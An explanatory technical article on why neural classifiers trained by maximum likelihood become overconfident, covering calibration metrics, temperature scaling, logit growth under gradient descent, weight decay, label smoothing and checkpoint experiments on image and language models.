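# Overfitting, Overconfidence and Training Checkpoints in Maximum-Likelihood Models

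## The question and its terms

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a question about a paragraph, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Most classifiers learn these probabilities by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the network's weights to give the correct labels in the training data as much probability as possible. The network is often overconfident in the labels it chooses. For example, it may give them a probability of 95% on average but be right only 85% of the time. This matters if someone uses that probability to decide whether a doctor should also look at a medical scan. A common explanation is that overconfidence starts late in training, when the network already classifies its training examples correctly but can still lower its loss by giving the same labels more probability. If so, an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the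 weights saved during training) should be less overconfident.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) raised this question about odd model behaviour in language tasks in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" was left. To check whether overfitting late in training might explain this, they repeated the procedure on checkpoints from every epoch (one pass through the training data), and the earlier checkpoints gave similar results.

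How much that result counts against the overfitting account depends on a handful of terms, some of which the literature uses loosely.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss

For an input with K possible labels, the last layer of the network outputs K real numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These are the logits, one unnormalised score per label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

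Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the predicted label. Training can likewise change the scale of the logits, which strongly affects the confidence, without changing their order, which determines the label.

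Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.83 for the first set of probabilities above and 0.44 after the doubling. For three labels, its maximum is about 1.10, when each has probability 1/3, and it approaches zero as one label's probability approaches 1.

Training by maximum likelihood minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for n examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ is

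$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss. A correct label with probability 0.67 adds 0.41 to the sum, one with probability 0.09 adds 2.41, and one with probability zero makes the loss infinite.

### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence $\hat{P}$ in its predicted label $\hat{Y}$ matches the chance that the label is right:

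$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, about 80 should be correct. Nobody can check this for every value of p with a finite test set, so the usual measure sorts predictions into M bins of similar confidence, $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

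$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the fraction of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, all at a confidence of 0.95, and 85 are right. They fall in one bin with a gap of |0.85 − 0.95|, so the ECE is 0.10. If the model makes another 100 predictions at 0.65 and 75 are right, the second bin also has a gap of 0.10. The ECE is still 0.10, even though average confidence and overall accuracy are now both 0.80. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but these errors don't cancel in the ECE because it uses absolute gaps.

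Overconfidence means average confidence above accuracy on a stated set of inputs. A high expected calibration error (ECE) alone is not evidence of overconfidence, because underconfidence also raises ECE. A 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested models on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They measured an ECE of 9.4% for ConvNeXt, a more recent image model, and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's error came from underconfidence.

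A well-calibrated model can still predict poorly. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no skill. The definition above also covers only the top label. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Classifier Calibration*, warn that this is much weaker than requiring the whole vector of probabilities to match the observed frequencies.

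### Why overconfidence needs explaining

It would be easy to suppose that a loss which always falls when the correct label gets more probability must push models towards overconfidence. In expectation it does no such thing. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of label k given the input. The expected loss of a prediction p is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, by Gibbs' inequality. So only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, and statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell give the argument in one line in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016).

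An example from Silva Filho and colleagues shows why the expectation matters. On a single instance of class 1, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same loss, because only the probability given to class 1 counts. Across a population whose true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0.0), the first has an expected loss of 0.50 and the second 0.64. An overconfident prediction of (0.95, 0.05, 0.0) also has an expected loss of 0.64. Compared with the first prediction, it lowers the loss on class-1 instances from 0.22 to 0.05 but raises the loss on the remaining fifth from 1.61 to 3.00.

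A model that minimized the expected loss would output the true conditional probabilities, so it would be calibrated. An actual network that is miscalibrated must therefore have fallen short of that minimum.

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change. A T above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that entropy never falls as T increases. T is chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out labelled data with the network's weights frozen, which is easy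 because T is the only unknown. At the best T, the average entropy of the outputs equals the model's NLL on that data, so the model is on average as uncertain as its results warrant. For the CIFAR-100 network above, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling minimises the same loss used to train the network, so it is puzzling that one parameter can remove an error that training millions of weights left behind. Mattei and Loureiro describe this paradox and give the classical answer that a large network overfits its training set, while a single parameter hardly can. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy, and because in theoretical work on logistic regression with many parameters, calibration does not always worsen as parameters are added.

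The guarantee can fail in at least two places, one of which is the sample. Training minimises an average over a finite set of examples. If each training input appears once with one label, a model reaches the lowest possible training loss by putting all the probability on that label, even where the true probability is 0.8. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. A well-trained network plausibly comes close to meeting this condition on its training data, but to be calibrated on new data it must meet the condition for the test loss. They suggest that training and test loss diverged for the image classifiers of the 2010s, which fitted small datasets completely, and are nearly equal for models trained on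 massive datasets. Consistent with this, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that base language models, whose only training is next-word prediction by maximum likelihood, are typically calibrated, and that later tuning by reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

The other weak point is the family of models. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression can be miscalibrated even when it is fitted to an entire population, which rules out overfitting. In their example, the two classes overlap in the middle of a line and separate at the ends. The true probability steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, and the best logistic curve does not match it.

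### Overfitting, convergence and overconfidence

Feng and colleagues took their checkpoint result to suggest that "better convergence in maximum likelihood training cannot fix the issues by itself". The wording is confusing because an earlier checkpoint is a less converged model. It conflates the claims that a model has overfitted its loss, that its optimiser has converged, and that the model is overconfident. Each can be true without the others, and they have different consequences for an early checkpoint.

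A model overfits its loss when its NLL rises on test data while falling on training data. This is a trend across checkpoints, so some earlier checkpoint has a lower test NLL than the last one. That earlier checkpoint is not necessarily more accurate or better calibrated. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, accuracy kept improving while the test NLL rose. Expected NLL is the sum of a calibration part, which correcting the probabilities would remove, and a refinement part, which remains because the model gives the same output to examples with different labels. In a ten-example illustration by Silva Filho and colleagues, the loss of 1.12 divides into 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement. A rise in NLL could come from either part, but if accuracy is holding up, calibration is the more likely source.

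The best checkpoint also depends on the score used to choose it. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes, in a comparison of image classifiers, that validation NLL favours checkpoints whose whole predicted distribution scores well, whereas validation accuracy ignores confidence and tends to favour checkpoints with more extreme probabilities.

Convergence describes only how close the optimiser has come to the minimum of the training loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on data that some linear rule can classify without error. On such data, the cross-entropy loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. Under gradient descent, the weights approach a fixed direction, but their size grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A model's predicted labels can therefore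 almost stop changing while its confidence keeps rising.

An early checkpoint must therefore have a higher training loss, and on separable data it will usually have smaller logits. It may be better or worse calibrated on new data as a result, depending on what the optimiser is converging to. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) reports training a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks. The model became overconfident after repeated passes over 10,000 images. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over the same number of passes when each pass used fresh images, so long optimisation was harmless when the training loss was a good stand-in for the test loss.

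Overconfidence is measured at one checkpoint on one set of inputs. A single measurement does not show whether other checkpoints are overconfident, since a model might be overconfident from the first epoch or only from the fiftieth. If overfitting of the loss in late training causes the overconfidence, then an earlier checkpoint should have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, and finding the same gap there counts against the explanation. The earlier checkpoint need not be the better model. In the run on 10,000 images, Carrell and colleagues found good calibration early on, when the test error was still above 20%.

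### Ordinary test data and unfamiliar inputs

All of this concerns test data from the same source as the training data, and the word "did" is not a question from that source. The expected NLL is an average over the training distribution, so kinds of input that never occur there contribute nothing to it, whatever the model outputs. A model could exactly minimize the expected loss, with perfect calibration on ordinary questions, and still assign a probability of 0.99 to an answer for "did".

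The word "overconfidence" fits such inputs badly. Feng and colleagues shortened inputs only as far as the model's prediction stayed the same, so its accuracy against the original answers did not change. Its confidence fell slightly on two of their three tasks and rose on the third, so the difference between confidence and accuracy hardly moved. The problem is that the shortened inputs no longer contain the information that would justify the answer, which the researchers confirmed by showing that people were less accurate on them. "High confidence on unfamiliar inputs" is a better description, with "overconfidence" kept for cases where correct labels exist and the input can support them.

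Corrupted photographs fall in between, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Hekler and colleagues tested image models on ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. Older models, which were already overconfident, became more so, while recent ones started out underconfident and moved closer to calibration. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images then made calibration worse. For a model called EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. Feng and colleagues objected to using temperature scaling on their shortened inputs for a related reason. It aligns confidence with accuracy over a whole dataset, which does not lower confidence on the particular inputs where it should be lower.

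An early checkpoint could therefore do well on ordinary test data and badly on shortened inputs. If a model becomes confident on a shortened input such as "did" because its logits grow late in training, earlier checkpoints should be less confident on it. If the model is confident because training never included such inputs, the confidence could appear as soon as the model can answer ordinary questions, and a low ECE on the test set would not reveal it.

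## Why maximum likelihood keeps raising confidence

A network's logits can keep growing after it has learned to classify its training examples, because the training loss keeps falling as they grow. The gradient of this loss determines how each training step changes the weights.

### The gradient on the logits

For a single example with correct label y, the NLL is $-\log p_y$. Substituting the softmax formula gives

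$$\ell = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ adds −1 for the correct label and nothing for the others. So the gradient is the predicted probability minus a target:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \tau_k$$

The target $\tau_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label, a pattern that machine learning researchers call one-hot. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first label correct, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the other two. (It does this by changing the weights that produce the logits.)

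The gradient is zero only when the prediction equals the target, which for a one-hot target means a probability of exactly 1. Softmax gives every label some probability at any finite logits, so the model never reaches that point. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) notes that a model can approach it by making the correct logit much larger than all the others. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the correct logit is still −0.01, even though the predicted label is already correct.

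If the target were (0.6, 0.4), training would stop raising the model's confidence at 0.6. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a blurry photo that would suit this target, with a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. But an image dataset usually contains each photo once, with one label. If the label is "shirt", the target is (1, 0), and the training example doesn't record the 40% chance of a T-shirt.

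The dataset as a whole may still contain this information. Among many blurry photos of the same kind, about 60% are labeled "shirt". If the model gives them all the same probability p of being a shirt, the average gradient on the shirt logit is p − 0.6, which is zero at the correct probability. One-hot labels lead to overconfidence when the model can distinguish the photos and fit each label separately.

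### Ten copies of one photo, or ten photos

Suppose a training set consists of ten copies of one photo, nine labeled A and one labeled B. The model must give every copy the same probability $p_A$ of label A. Each copy labeled A contributes $p_A - 1$ to the gradient on A's logit, and the copy labeled B contributes $p_A$, for a total of $10p_A - 9$. This is zero at $p_A = 0.9$, where A's logit exceeds B's by log 9, or about 2.2. Training moves the gap toward this value from either side, so the model stays at 0.9 however long training continues. Its average loss there is 0.33, the entropy of a 90/10 split, and no choice of weights can lower it.

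Now suppose the training set has ten different photos, again nine with label A and one with label B, and the model is flexible enough to classify all ten correctly. Doubling the weights of the final layer (including any constant terms) doubles every logit gap, which lowers the loss on every photo. If all the gaps are 2.2, the average loss is 0.105. At 4.4 it is 0.012, and at 8.8 it is 0.00015. Every further doubling lowers the loss again, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. As the weights grow, the probability the model assigns to label B for the tenth photo approaches 1, whether the photo really shows B or an annotator made a mistake.

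Real training sets lie between these extremes. Early in training, a network plausibly gives similar photos similar outputs, so conflicting labels among them limit its confidence, as with the repeated photo. Later it can tell the photos apart, and the conflicting labels no longer limit its confidence. The overfitting account attributes overconfidence to this change.

Unlike photos, short passages of text do recur. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, uses the example "She is excellent at her role as a". In a large text collection, "doctor", "lawyer" and "mother" may all follow this context, with different frequencies, while "run" never does. He studied a simplified language model that represents each context by a fixed vector and trains only the final linear layer. Under gradient descent, the logit gaps between words that followed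 a context settle at the logarithms of their observed frequency ratios, while the gaps between those words and the ones that never followed it grow without limit. For a context followed nine times by A, once by B and never by C, the gap between A and B would settle at about 2.2, while their gaps over C would keep growing. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) describes the same pattern when the context vectors are also treated as trainable.

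Thrampoulidis's result holds if the vectors have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. For a linear layer, this is far from practice, although he notes that nonlinear networks could manage with fewer dimensions. Also, only short contexts repeat often enough to keep confidence from rising indefinitely. A passage of several hundred words rarely occurs twice, so it has a single next word, like a photo with one label. Whether confidence keeps rising on such a passage depends on whether the model can separate it from similar ones.

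### The effect on test data

Take a test set with two labels on which a model is 90% accurate, and suppose that the logit of the predicted label exceeds the other by the same gap m on every example. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the test NLL is

$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,\log(1+e^{m})$$

The table shows what happens as the gap doubles. For comparison, it includes the loss on a training set with the same gaps but only correct predictions.

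| Logit gap | Confidence | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Training NLL | Test NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.287 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 90% | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.45 |
| 8.8 | 0.9998 | 90% | 0.100 | 0.00015 | 0.88 |

The training loss falls at every step, but the test loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. An earlier checkpoint with a gap of 1.1 would be underconfident and have a higher ECE than any of the later ones.

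As the gap m grows beyond 2.2, the test NLL rises without limit, while the ECE levels off. Each wrong prediction has a loss of about m, so the test NLL approaches 0.1m. The ECE cannot exceed 0.10, because the confidence cannot exceed 1 and the accuracy is 0.90. Increasing the gap from 4.4 to 8.8 nearly doubles the test NLL but adds only 0.012 to the ECE. The test NLL can therefore rise steeply late in training even when overconfidence has almost stopped growing, and someone comparing only late checkpoints could see large differences in loss and hardly any in calibration.

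Assuming equal gaps is a simplification, since models tend to be less confident where they are wrong. But scaling affects all inputs alike. For example, doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles the logit gap on every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data.

### How fast the weights grow

The growth slows down as it proceeds. Consider a model with a single weight w and one training example, on which the logit gap is w itself. Under gradient descent with very small steps, w grows at a rate equal to the probability still missing from the correct label:

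$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 1 - p = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If w = 0 at t = 0, the solution satisfies $w + e^w = t + 1$. The gap w reaches 2.2 at t ≈ 10, 4.4 at t ≈ 85 and 8.8 at t ≈ 6,640. For large t, w is close to log t.

Soudry and colleagues proved that any linear classifier behaves this way on separable data. For two labels, written as $y_n = \pm 1$, and inputs $x_n$, the weights after t steps are

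$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one for which $y_n\,\hat{w}^{\top}x_n \ge 1$ on every training example. This maximum-margin solution gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the logarithmic term eventually dominates.

Their proof that the weights cannot converge starts with any vector that classifies every training example correctly. Each example's contribution to the gradient has a negative component along that vector, so the contributions cannot cancel at any finite weights. Yet gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient toward zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.

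The direction of the weight vector settles because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its logit gap. Once the weights are large, the examples with the smallest gaps dominate the gradient, so further updates are essentially combinations of those few examples. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the final direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the training time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the norm (the vector's length) with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction. The rotation can still improve accuracy, but the growth raises the loss on the examples that remain wrong. Soudry and colleagues showed that the validation loss grows at least as fast as log t if the maximum-margin solution misclassifies even one validation example.

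They also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Most of the gain in accuracy came by epoch 400, when the error was 9.1% and the validation loss was 0.77.

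Soudry and colleagues concluded that such a rise in loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advised using the validation error to decide when to stop training. Their advice is reasonable when only the labels are needed. Someone who uses the probabilities has reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint, though the experiment did not measure calibration.

### What carries over to deep networks

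The theorem applies directly to a deep network only in special cases, for example if the earlier layers stop changing and their outputs are linearly separable. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended it to networks whose output is multiplied by $c^L$, for some fixed L, when all the weights are multiplied by c. Many fully connected and convolutional networks without bias terms (constants added within a layer) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, the weight norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. This is slower than in a linear classifier, but the output grows as the L-th power of the norm, so the logits still grow roughly as log t.

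*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for networks that only approximately have this scaling property, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The norm again grows without limit while the direction converges. The proof assumes two labels, an exponential loss in place of cross-entropy, and a training loss already below a threshold that depends on the network.

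For deep networks, the guarantee is weaker than for linear models. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but a local solution can satisfy them too. The logarithmic rate holds only for ordinary step sizes. Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and increased the learning rate as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs the training loss was below $10^{-800}$, which implies logit gaps of more than 1,800 on every training image.

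A different optimiser can also change the direction. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reviews results for Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam approaches the same direction as gradient descent if a small stabilising constant in its formula stays fixed, but maximises a different kind of margin without that constant. With any optimiser, though, the training loss on separable data can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit.

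These theorems apply only to networks that eventually classify their whole training set correctly. Lyu and Li defend the assumption that a network will do so by pointing out that image networks can easily fit even random labels. The assumption is much less plausible for a language model that sees most of its training text only once.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found direct evidence of logit scaling in small networks. They trained a fully connected network and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. When the researchers modified the optimiser to remove the part of each layer's gradient that points along its current weights, the networks learned to solve unseen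 additions much sooner.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) tested whether this modification reduces overconfidence. Hedges trained an 18-layer image network on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, 20 times with each optimiser. Average confidence was 0.920 with the standard optimiser and 0.914 with the modified one. Accuracy was about 75% with both, so nearly all the overconfidence remained. This is weak evidence against the scaling account, because the modification did not keep the weights small. The final norms were almost identical, at 79.69 and 79.72, and the standard runs already used weight decay.

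The result does show that the total weight norm is an imperfect guide to confidence, since the average largest logit differed (13.6 versus 13.0). The two can diverge partly because many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant leaves the output essentially unchanged, so those weights can grow without raising confidence.

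### What stops the growth

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. For plain gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where λ sets the strength. Scaling up the weights can save at most the remaining training loss, while the penalty grows with the square of the scale, so a finite minimum now exists. In the one-weight example it lies where the two forces balance:

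$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

With λ = 0.001, the gap stops growing at about 5.2 and the confidence at 0.995. The confidence stops at 0.97 with λ = 0.01 and at 0.84 with λ = 0.1. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues also tracked weight norms in a 50-layer network in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They suggest that this limit on the weights may explain why weight decay improves calibration. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025), the weight norm of deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily without weight decay but not with it.

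Weight decay limits confidence but doesn't ensure that it matches accuracy. In the one-weight example, λ would have to be about 0.045 for confidence to match a true accuracy of 90%, but this value can't be determined from a training set that the model fits perfectly. Too much weight decay causes underconfidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) found underconfidence in graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. It proves that weight decay on the final layer acts like a temperature above 1, which made these already underconfident models even less confident.

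Label noise stops the weights from growing if the model cannot fit the wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and a small model cannot classify those examples as labelled. Scaling up the weights then raises the loss on them, and at some finite scale this cancels the gain on the rest, as it does for the photo repeated ten times. A larger model may fit the wrong labels too. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear classifiers with at least as many weights as training examples. If the inputs are linearly independent, the equations $w^{\top}x_n = y_n$ have a solution for any labels, so the training data are separable even when the labels are noisy. The weights then grow without limit, and the paper proves that calibration worsens.

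Label smoothing acts like label noise that no model can fit. It replaces each one-hot target with a mixture of that target and a uniform distribution over all the labels. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* gave the uniform distribution a weight of 0.1 in its ImageNet experiments. With 1,000 classes, the target was 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the correct label's logit exceeds each of the others by log 9001, or about 9.1. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two 50-layer networks and found that with smoothing, the gaps clustered around the theoretical value and fewer were extreme. However, smoothing softens the target equally for a clear photo and a blurry one, so it does not supply information about which labels are uncertain.

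Training often ends first. In the one-weight example, stopping at t ≈ 10 leaves a confidence of 0.9, the same as unlimited training would with λ = 0.045. Reducing the learning rate has a similar effect to stopping sooner, because t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. After a tenfold cut, each epoch adds a tenth as much to t.

Wu and colleagues compared early stopping with an explicit penalty for smooth convex losses in general. The ratio of the two resulting weight vectors' norms always lies between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Confidence can still differ substantially within these bounds, since tripling a logit gap of 2.2 raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.9986.

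If nothing else stops confidence from rising, rounding eventually does. In the 32-bit arithmetic that Prieto and colleagues used for most of their experiments, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct logit leads by about 16, rounding therefore erases the other labels' probability, and the computed loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly zero. In the one-weight example, this happens after t ≈ 8 million, when the confidence is about 0.9999999.

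## Confidence and loss across epochs in image classifiers

The standard evidence of loss overfitting in large image classifiers is a training run by Guo and colleagues, who trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-100. They used stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately at epoch 250. The model then overfitted to NLL for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%, which is about 200 more correct predictions on the 10,000 test images.

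Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". The curves support this only indirectly, because they show error and NLL but not ECE. Still, worse calibration is the most likely reason for NLL to rise while accuracy improves. They report the same trend for "some miscalibrated models" but don't specify how many.

Feng and colleagues, whose checkpoint test on shortened inputs started from this result, summarized it as showing that a network late in training lowers its loss by producing low-entropy outputs, without improving its validation accuracy. But Guo and colleagues did report an improvement. In their run, validation error reached its minimum at a later epoch than validation loss, and the two-point fall in test error happened while the NLL was overfitting.

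The two-point gain in accuracy late in training means that the network was still learning to tell classes apart, because growing logits alone would leave the predicted labels unchanged. An earlier checkpoint is therefore a slightly worse classifier as well as a less confident one. The misstatement that late training brought no gain in accuracy matters little for Feng and colleagues' results, since they were testing whether earlier checkpoints respond differently to shortened inputs.

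### Depth, width and regularisation

Guo and colleagues also compared networks at the end of training. A five-layer network of a 1998 design called LeNet had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a 110-layer ResNet was far more confident than accurate. To find out what had changed between the two designs, they varied one feature at a time:

| Feature varied | Network | Effect on calibration |
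| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | ECE grew substantially with more layers |
| Width | 14-layer ResNet | ECE grew substantially with more filters per layer |
| Batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | ECE was higher with it, although accuracy was slightly better |
| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | ECE kept falling with more decay, well past the setting with the best accuracy |

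(A filter is a small pattern detector that a convolutional layer slides across the image. Batch normalisation is a type of normalisation layer that uses averages over the current batch of training images.)

The findings on depth, width and weight decay are consistent with the account of growing logits, because a bigger network can fit more of its training images and weight decay limits how far the weights can grow. Batch normalisation is harder to explain this way. Its effect held at both high and low learning rates, but the researchers could not say exactly how it changes the final predictions.

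They prefaced these findings with the words "we cannot claim causality". Adding layers changes a network's capacity, but also its accuracy and how quickly it fits the training data. If a deep network fits the training set by epoch 100 and a shallow one only by epoch 200, the deep one has 100 more epochs in which its logits can grow. The deep network would then be more confident at the end of training, even if both would have become equally overconfident with enough time. Tracking calibration during training avoids this problem.

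### Right and wrong predictions

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. They recorded the test ECE at each epoch. They also computed the average NLL and the entropy of the outputs separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

After epoch 150, the test NLL rose markedly and the test ECE also rose. The increase in NLL came entirely from misclassified images, while the NLL on correctly classified images continued to fall. Entropy on the test images fell throughout training in both groups, so the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

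Some of this follows from the definition of the loss, since higher confidence always lowers the loss on correct predictions. With two labels, raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.095 on each correct prediction but raises it by 2.30 on each wrong one, so one wrong prediction offsets the reduction from about 24 correct ones.

The fall in entropy on misclassified images is more informative, because a network could improve its test NLL by becoming more confident on the images it gets right while staying unsure about the rest. This network became more confident on both correctly classified and misclassified images, as it would if training were making all its logits larger.

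Some of the rise in average loss among misclassified images may occur because the group changes during training. When accuracy improves, the images that the network newly gets right are probably near misses, which had fairly low losses for wrong predictions. If four misclassified images have losses of 1, 1, 4 and 4, their average loss is 2.5. If the network then corrects the two near misses, the average for the remaining two is 4, even though their losses have not changed. This effect cannot explain the rise in average NLL over the whole test set, because that average does not depend on how the images are grouped.

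### Weight norms and learning rates

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that growing weights caused the growing confidence. To check, they trained three more networks, with γ set to 1, 2 and 3, using focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss on each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where p is the probability of the correct label. When γ is 2, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 counts for only a hundredth of its usual loss, so raising that probability further reduces the loss by much less.

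They then compared the norms of the weights in the last layer, a sensible place to look because no normalisation layer follows it. At first, the cross-entropy network had the smallest norm of the four. Between epochs 150 and 250, as that network was becoming miscalibrated, the order reversed completely and it ended up with the largest norm. The test NLL of the focal-loss networks stayed low.

The timing supports the explanation based on growing logits, but the weight norm cannot be the whole explanation. On correctly classified images, the focal-loss networks had higher NLL, and so lower confidence, throughout training, even in the early epochs when they had the larger last-layer weights. Logits also depend on the last layer's input features and on how well these align with the weights.

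The comparison also does not show that the larger norm caused the overconfidence. Focal loss directly weakens the incentive for high confidence, so it could lower both the confidence and the norm without one causing the other. To isolate the norm's effect, an experimenter would have to limit the norm while keeping the ordinary loss. Weight decay comes close to this. It improved calibration in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but it also changed the accuracy. Hedges's modified optimiser left the final norm almost unchanged.

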